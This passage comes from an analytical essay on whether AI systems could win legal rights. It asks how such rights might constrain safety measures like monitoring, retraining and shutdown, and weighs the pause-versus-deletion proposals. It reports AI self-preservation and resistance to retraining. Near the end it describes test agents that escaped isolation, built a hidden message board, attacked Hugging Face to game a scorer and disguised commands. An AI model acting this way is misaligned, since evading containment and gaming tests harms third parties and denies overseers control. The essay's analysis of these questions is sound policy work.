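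The 2045 figures for grants are the least reliable because they extrapolate from only ten animal cases to a date two decades away, and AI systems may change radically by then. Flyvbjerg warns that a reference class can miss outcomes with no historical precedent, and a legal system that has to deal with digital minds would be such an outcome.

### Events that should change the estimates

The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court could provide the first test at any time. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reports that the elephants' lawyer asked the justices on 9 November to grant the elephants a hearing on whether they can go free. A win would secure only that hearing, not their release, but it would be the first win for an animal in the American campaign.

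Under Davidson's method, with a first-trial chance of 1 in 100, replacing the tenth loss with a win doubles the next case's chance of winning from 1 in 110 to 1 in 55. The chance of at least one win in the next ten cases rises from 8% to 16%. The increase should be smaller for AI systems, because the ruling would concern living animals. A loss in Hawaii would not change these estimates, since the ten losses already include it.

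| Event | Estimate affected | Rough effect |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer sues for a particular AI system, with expert evidence | Protective, stage 3 | Up to about two in three within two years |
| A developer erases the only copies of a popular model | Protective, stage 3 | Doubles the yearly rate for a year or so |
| Delaware passes its bill in 2027 | Commercial, stage 3, US | Moves the 2030 figure to the top of its range |
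| An American legislature lets AI systems hold property | Commercial, stage 5, US | Above 50% within five years |
| Congress passes an exclusion statute | Stage 5, US | Cuts both estimates by at least half |
| A third of Americans come to think that some AI is sentient | Protective, stage 5, US | Raises the 2045 figure by about half |

If a lawyer took up Brunell's case and argued for the four entities at the hearing that the Vermont Superior Court promised, stage 3 would arrive years before the middle of its range. An appellate ruling that chatbot output is protected speech should raise the commercial estimates by only a few points, because the right would belong to a company or its users.

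A continued absence of lawsuits should also count as evidence. If no lawyer has sued on behalf of an AI system by the end of 2030, Sevilla and Erdil's T will be eight years instead of four, and the upper rate for protective claims should fall by half, to 0.125 a year.

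## How could rights claims limit safety measures?

Developers control an AI model mainly by treating it as their property. They read its reasoning, test it in staged situations, retrain it when it misbehaves, and switch it off when they no longer need it. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims pointed out that doing the same things to a human would raise questions about surveillance, deception, alteration and death. They found a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare. Caviola and Saad's experts were split on this point. Long, Sebo and Sims recommended looking for measures that serve both aims. Storing a retired model is one candidate, because it avoids deleting the model and preserves evidence for safety researchers.

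A moral tension restricts a developer only when a court or legislature turns it into a legal duty. But a lawsuit can slow a developer down even before a court rules on it.

### What a court could order

| Legal mechanism | When it binds a developer | Delay from a losing suit |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order against altering or retiring a model | Stage 2, if the judge grants it | Up to several weeks if granted, almost none if refused |
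| Duty to preserve weights | Stage 5, or a statute | Deletion may have to wait until the suit ends |
| Hearing before shutdown | Stage 5, and usually a statute as well | Little |
| Privacy limits on monitoring | Stage 5, and usually a statute as well | Little |
| Consent to testing or retraining | Stage 5 | Only if a judge freezes the model in the meantime |
| Property rights | Stage 5, probably after a statute | Hardly any |

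A court can issue an emergency order before it decides anything about rights. In federal court, an order issued without hearing the other side lapses after 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for another 14. A preliminary injunction, which follows a hearing, can last until the case ends. The court may require the applicant to put up money to cover the developer's losses in case the order proves wrong, and few chatbot users could afford to guarantee the cost of running a large model for a month.

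The usual federal test resembles Vermont's. It comes from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), another dispute over whales and Navy sonar, and considers the applicant's likelihood of success, irreparable harm, the balance of hardship and the public interest. The Navy won because the Court thought realistic training for its crews outweighed any harm to marine mammals. A developer with good evidence that a model is dangerous would similarly argue that public safety outweighs any harm to the model.

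The danger of an emergency order depends on its wording. An order not to delete a model still lets the developer take it offline, but an order not to alter it, roughly what Brunell wanted in Vermont, could block a repair. Suppose a company discovers that a certain phrase makes its chatbot reveal other users' medical records. Under an order with no exception for repairs, the company would have to go back to the judge before fixing the flaw.

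If the judge refuses the order, the developer can proceed, because filing a suit or appealing a loss doesn't suspend its plans unless a judge separately orders a pause. Any further delay is mostly voluntary, such as when a cautious legal department advises waiting a day for the ruling. Waiting a day could matter a great deal in an emergency, though it hardly matters for a planned retirement.

A losing suit is more likely to delay a model's deletion. American companies must keep relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, and the most important evidence in a suit about a model is the model itself. In 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted about four months. A similar order for a model's weights would cost less, because the developer could store one copy offline.

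A permanent right to preservation could conflict with protections for people. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. Stored weights are also a target for thieves, though a company that keeps dozens of old models already faces that risk.

Constitutional due process binds only governments, so a private developer could shut down an AI system recognised as a legal person without a hearing, unless another law forbade it. The Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery also binds private parties, and PETA relied on it when it sued SeaWorld on behalf of five orcas. A federal judge in California dismissed that suit in 2012, ruling that the amendment covers only human beings. Lawyers for an AI system would face the same objection.

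The Fourth Amendment's protection from unreasonable searches also restrains only governments, so a developer could keep reading its model's reasoning. But companies have had some protection under the amendment since *Hale v. Henkel*, and a company run by an AI agent could cite that case if a regulator demanded the agent's logs. The right would belong to the company, as with the free speech defences that Schneier criticises.

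A consent requirement would interfere with safety work most directly. Some tests work only if the system does not know it is being tested, so asking permission would invalidate them. A system with bad goals would also have a strong reason to refuse retraining. The law sometimes overrides a person's refusal of medical treatment. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court let a prison give antipsychotic drugs to a dangerous, mentally ill inmate against his will, and it accepted a review by prison staff and doctors in place of a judge. A legislature that gave AI systems a right to refuse retraining could include a similar exception.

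Property rights would let an AI agent pay for computing power, hire people and retain lawyers, so it could keep running elsewhere after its developer had switched it off. They would not directly restrict what the developer could do to the model. An agent with money could also pay for contested cases, which a shortage of funds now holds back. A losing claim to property would do little harm, since a court would probably freeze the disputed money while it decided the case.

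Most of these mechanisms require a grant of rights, and the estimated chance of a protective grant in the United States by 2045 is only 4% to 16%. For the next few years, the realistic constraints are a carelessly worded emergency order, the duty to keep evidence, and developers' own caution.

### The fear of losing the off-switch

Several prominent people in AI safety oppose rights for AI because they expect to need to shut systems down. Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian in December 2025 that advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes his conclusion that "eventually giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down." He worries that rights would give a system inclined to resist shutdown a legal way to do so.

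That conclusion follows from a right to keep running, but not from a right to hold a bank account or to have one's weights stored. Still, a right can interfere with safety measures without being absolute. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends rights for some possible AI systems, concedes in *Debatable AI Persons* that even partial legal protection would hamper shut-off, testing, confinement and involuntary modification. Because he supports such rights, his concession is good evidence that the conflict is more than an opponent's talking point.

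Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman worries at least as much about training as about law. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) objects to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". He argues that a system trained this way will come to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections. He thinks a system smarter than humanity would be hard enough to control, and that controlling one that believes it has rights "may well be impossible".

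If he is right, the danger does not depend on the courts, because a model might believe it had been wronged even if judges dismissed every claim. Laws that deny personhood would therefore not help much. His position on evidence is also unclear. He says flatly in the essay that AIs do not feel or suffer, but *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he would consider rights if he saw evidence of consciousness. Such evidence would strengthen the moral case for rights without making the system any easier to control.

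The physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari put the point more bluntly at Davos in January 2026. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) cites their panel for the view that granting robots rights and then building superintelligence would be "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history". A right that looks harmless for today's chatbots would still be in force when a far more capable system could use it, and legislatures are slow to repeal rights. An expiry date in the law would partly address this, but only if legislators let the law expire.

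Hoel and Aguirre make the opposing case at greatest length, describing a "rights monster" that results when each right helps AI systems win the next. They argue that people see a mind in a chatbot far more readily than in a company, and that a chatbot, unlike a company, can argue for itself. Some systems would therefore use almost any right they got to press for full personhood, whether or not they deserved it. Copying makes this worse, since a system with a vote could outvote humanity by duplicating itself. Hoel (2026) writes in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that AI rights inherently mean a loss of control, because freedom from control is "what rights are for".

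Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons to keep control of AI systems, and want courts to be able to identify each system and examine how it reached its decisions. They also recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This would ease the moral conflict by avoiding systems with a claim to protection, but only if someone knew which designs were conscious, and the science is far from settled enough for a regulator to certify that.

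Hoel's definition ties rights too closely to freedom from control. Prisoners have many rights but very little of that freedom, and the state can quarantine a person who has done nothing wrong. The slippery-slope argument is stronger, and corporate history gives it some support, since companies went from suing over seized silver to paying for election campaigns. But that expansion took two centuries, and companies still cannot vote or refuse to incriminate themselves. Copying is the most serious problem because it affects even modest rights. One hearing is a small burden, but a developer that runs ten thousand copies of a model might have to provide ten thousand hearings.

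These six opponents' opinions are not all independent. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which led the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Tegmark coordinated the declaration, and Bengio signed it.

### A switch that only pauses

Alexander and Simon replied to these critics in October 2026. They ask how American law would treat an AI system that deserved rights, though they do not recommend building one and do not want rights for current systems. Their answer depends on the difference between an off-switch, which pauses a system, and a kill switch, which destroys it.

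They argue that an AI system with company-like status would pose no new difficulty, because a state can already dissolve a company. A new difficulty would arise only if the law recognised an AI system as a natural person. They would reserve that status for systems that can reason, govern themselves, remain the same individual over time, and make and keep promises. Consciousness might also be a requirement. A system that nobody could align with human values would probably not qualify, so its developer could still switch it off.

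An AI person would then have a right to what Alexander and Simon call continuity of existence, which would include protection from permanent deletion and a right to keep a single, unified identity. A pause would not violate this right as long as the developer saved the system's weights and its state, meaning its memory and any tasks in progress. The pause would restrict only the system's liberty, and the law routinely restricts liberty. Unlike a detained human, who loses part of a lifetime, a paused system would experience nothing and could resume where it had stopped.

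Even if AI systems had rights, humans would keep their right to protection, and governments would keep their duty to provide it. Courts settle conflicts between rights by asking whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. If pausing an AI system is enough to protect people, this test permits the pause but weighs against deletion. Alexander and Simon find precedents for such restrictions in quarantine, which *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) helped to justify, and in the commitment of dangerous psychiatric patients, for which *Addington v. Texas* (1979) requires clear and convincing evidence.

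Under the proposed procedure, a monitoring AI with no personhood of its own watches for signs of danger and pauses any AI person that shows them. A board of humans and AI persons then reviews the case, and a representative the system chose in advance speaks for it. The board can restore the system or keep it paused, but the government has to justify each extension of the pause and perhaps pay for research into a cure. Retraining could be the equivalent of compulsory psychiatric treatment. If the system has already done serious harm, it gets a trial with a higher standard of proof, and deletion would count as a death penalty.

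Alexander and Simon also think this could make shutdown much easier in practice. A system that expects to be deleted has a strong reason to resist, and a credible promise to bring it back would weaken that reason.

This argument's central legal claim is sound. American law already restrains people who have rights, and personhood would not in itself forbid a temporary pause. Bengio's statement that rights would make shutdown illegal is too broad as a prediction about courts. The argument's practical claims are weaker.

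The monitoring AI has to inspect the internal workings of AI persons to find the dangerous ones. Alexander and Simon acknowledge in a footnote that a right to privacy might conflict with continuous inspection, but they leave that question to later work. The off-switch depends on the answer, because a board cannot pause a dangerous system if nobody was allowed to detect the threat.

Their criteria for personhood also assume that somebody can tell which systems are trustworthy. The worst case for safety is a system that passes every test, gains recognition and then turns out to be dangerous. Its lawyer could then use the rule against unnecessary restrictions to argue that even a pause goes too far, because cutting the system's internet connection would be enough. A judge might have to settle that technical dispute while the system is still running.

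A pause may become permanent, which Alexander and Simon accept would be equivalent to deletion. They also accept that reviving a system carries some risk. If researchers never learn how to fix a dangerous system, its regular reviews would either become a formality or end in the release of something unsafe. Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its released models for at least the company's lifetime as proof that storage is affordable. But they also require developers to save the state of every running copy, which may be lost if a developer cuts the power in a hurry.

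### Would limited rights make AI safer?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, defend AI rights without relying on AI welfare. They expect companies to build systems that can pursue their own long-term plans and have goals that conflict with ours. Humans would want to switch off or retrain such a system, and the system would have reason to prevent that. The paper models this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides would be better off at peace but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

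*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. Humans and AI systems could then make many small deals, and a side that attacked the other would lose all future deals. The paper argues that a law against cruelty to AI would do little for safety because it would give neither side anything to trade. It also presents these basic private rights as a prerequisite for further regulation of AI systems.

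Suppose, to use invented figures, that trade brings an AI system 3 units a year and that the bargain has a 90% chance each year of lasting into the next. The system's expected earnings are 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 30 units. If attacking is worth 20 units on average, after allowing for the chance of failure, the system gains more by continuing to trade. If it trusts humans less and puts the chance of the bargain lasting at 80%, trade is worth 15 units and attacking becomes the better option.

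So the bargain depends on trust, which a legislature can weaken at any time by threatening to take the rights back. It also depends on the balance of power. If the system became capable enough for an attack to be worth 40 units, even a 90% chance of survival would not deter it. Owning property might speed up that change by letting the system buy more computing power. The argument therefore works best for systems roughly equal to us, and worst for the superintelligence that Tegmark and Harari have in mind. A sympathetic forum post, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, admits that granting rights in response to signs of misalignment appears risky.

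Alexander and Simon doubt that economic rights are enough when a system's existence is at stake, because a state can dissolve a company despite its economic rights. They think only the rights of a natural person might reliably secure the system's cooperation. The two proposals therefore support different lawsuits. If Salib and Goldstein are right, the claims people have filed, which seek to stop a chatbot's deletion, would do little for human safety even if they succeeded.

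### Suspending agents during an escape

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some of the agents, mostly ones whose tasks were impossible by mistake, looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but these agents noticed traces of others in a shared software store and turned it into a message board on the evening of 8 July. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

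About 700 agents from this group took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that began on 11 July. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended, and METR could not establish why so many stopped at once. The non-profits' lawsuit against AI developers, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, alleges that OpenAI discovered the escape only days later. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that it won't happen again.

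The agents were trying to get a passing score, so the incident is no evidence for Suleyman's fear of systems that feel entitled to rights. A right to own property probably would not have restrained them, because Salib and Goldstein's bargain depends on agents having lasting goals and future income to lose, and these runs lasted only days.

Suppose a developer notices a similar attack in progress and decides to suspend every agent on the message board at once. Someone asks a judge for an emergency order to block the suspension. Test agents have no customers, so the applicant might be a campaign group, or a human who received a plea from an agent that had reached the internet. The table applies the four factors from *Winter*. The personhood columns assume that the law recognises each agent as a natural person with a right to continued existence that it can enforce against the developer.

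| Factor | No personhood | Personhood, suspension with state saved | Personhood, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to win? | No, since nobody in the case holds the right | Probably not, because a pause restricts only liberty | Quite possibly |
| Irreparable harm? | None to the applicant | Slight | Total |
| Balance of hardship | Favours the developer | Favours the developer and the victim of the attack | Favours the agents, once they are offline |
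| Public interest | Suspend | Suspend | Keep them stored until a hearing |
| Probable result | Refused | Refused | Order against deletion only |

Personhood affects whether the developer may delete the agents, but not whether it may suspend them. A sensible judge would let the developer suspend them but order it to save their weights, state and logs. Investigators would want the logs anyway, but saving the state of 1,200 running agents could take time that the victim of the attack doesn't have.

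The larger danger is that a judge will have to rule without enough time to consider the case properly. The attack on Hugging Face started one day and faded the next. If a judge had delayed a suspension for 24 hours to read the papers, most of the attack could have run its course under the court's protection. A statute that recognised AI persons could prevent this by barring courts from delaying an emergency suspension and allowing them only to review it afterwards.

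*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerns the related question of how much procedure the government owes someone before it takes something away. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and the Supreme Court held that a hearing afterward was enough. Courts weigh the private interest at stake, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistake, including how much extra safeguards would reduce it. Suppose a federal agency orders the suspension, so that this test applies.

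Without personhood, only the developer is owed due process, because the agency is interfering with its property. A developer that wants the suspension will not complain, but one that objects, perhaps because the agents are earning it money, could demand a hearing. A suspension can therefore end up in court even if no AI system ever has rights.

If the agents were legal persons, their interest in avoiding a pause would be real but small, as long as they could resume. The risk of pausing agents by mistake would be large, because a suspension of all 1,200 agents on the board would include about 500 that had not joined the attack. If the agency could not tell which agents were on the board and stopped 20,000, at most 3.5% of them would have been attackers.

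A hearing beforehand would not reduce that risk by much, though, because a judge could not determine in an evening which agents were guilty. METR's investigation took three people six days at OpenAI, and they still had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their commands.

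The government's interest in stopping a live attack is also very strong, so the test favours suspending first and holding the hearing afterwards. Long before *Mathews*, in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors act without a prior hearing to seize and destroy food they believed to be rotten, because the owner could sue for compensation later.

The chicken precedent would not justify deleting an AI person, because a person who no longer exists cannot benefit from compensation. The government also has much less reason to hurry once the agents are offline. Under *Mathews*, it would have to hold the hearing before deleting them, unless it could not keep the stored copies secure. This matches Alexander and Simon's distinction between the two switches, and their answer to Bengio is sound on these facts.

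The later hearings would take the most time. At one hour per agent, 1,200 hearings would fill 150 eight-hour days, though a court could group agents that had behaved alike. The court would also have to decide what to do with the 500 that had not attacked anyone. Restoring them would mean restarting a hacking test that the developer had cancelled, on machines it now wanted for something else. Alexander and Simon do not take a position on whether AI persons would have a right to the energy they need to run. Without that right, the developer could leave the innocent agents in storage indefinitely, which Alexander and Simon consider the same as deleting them.
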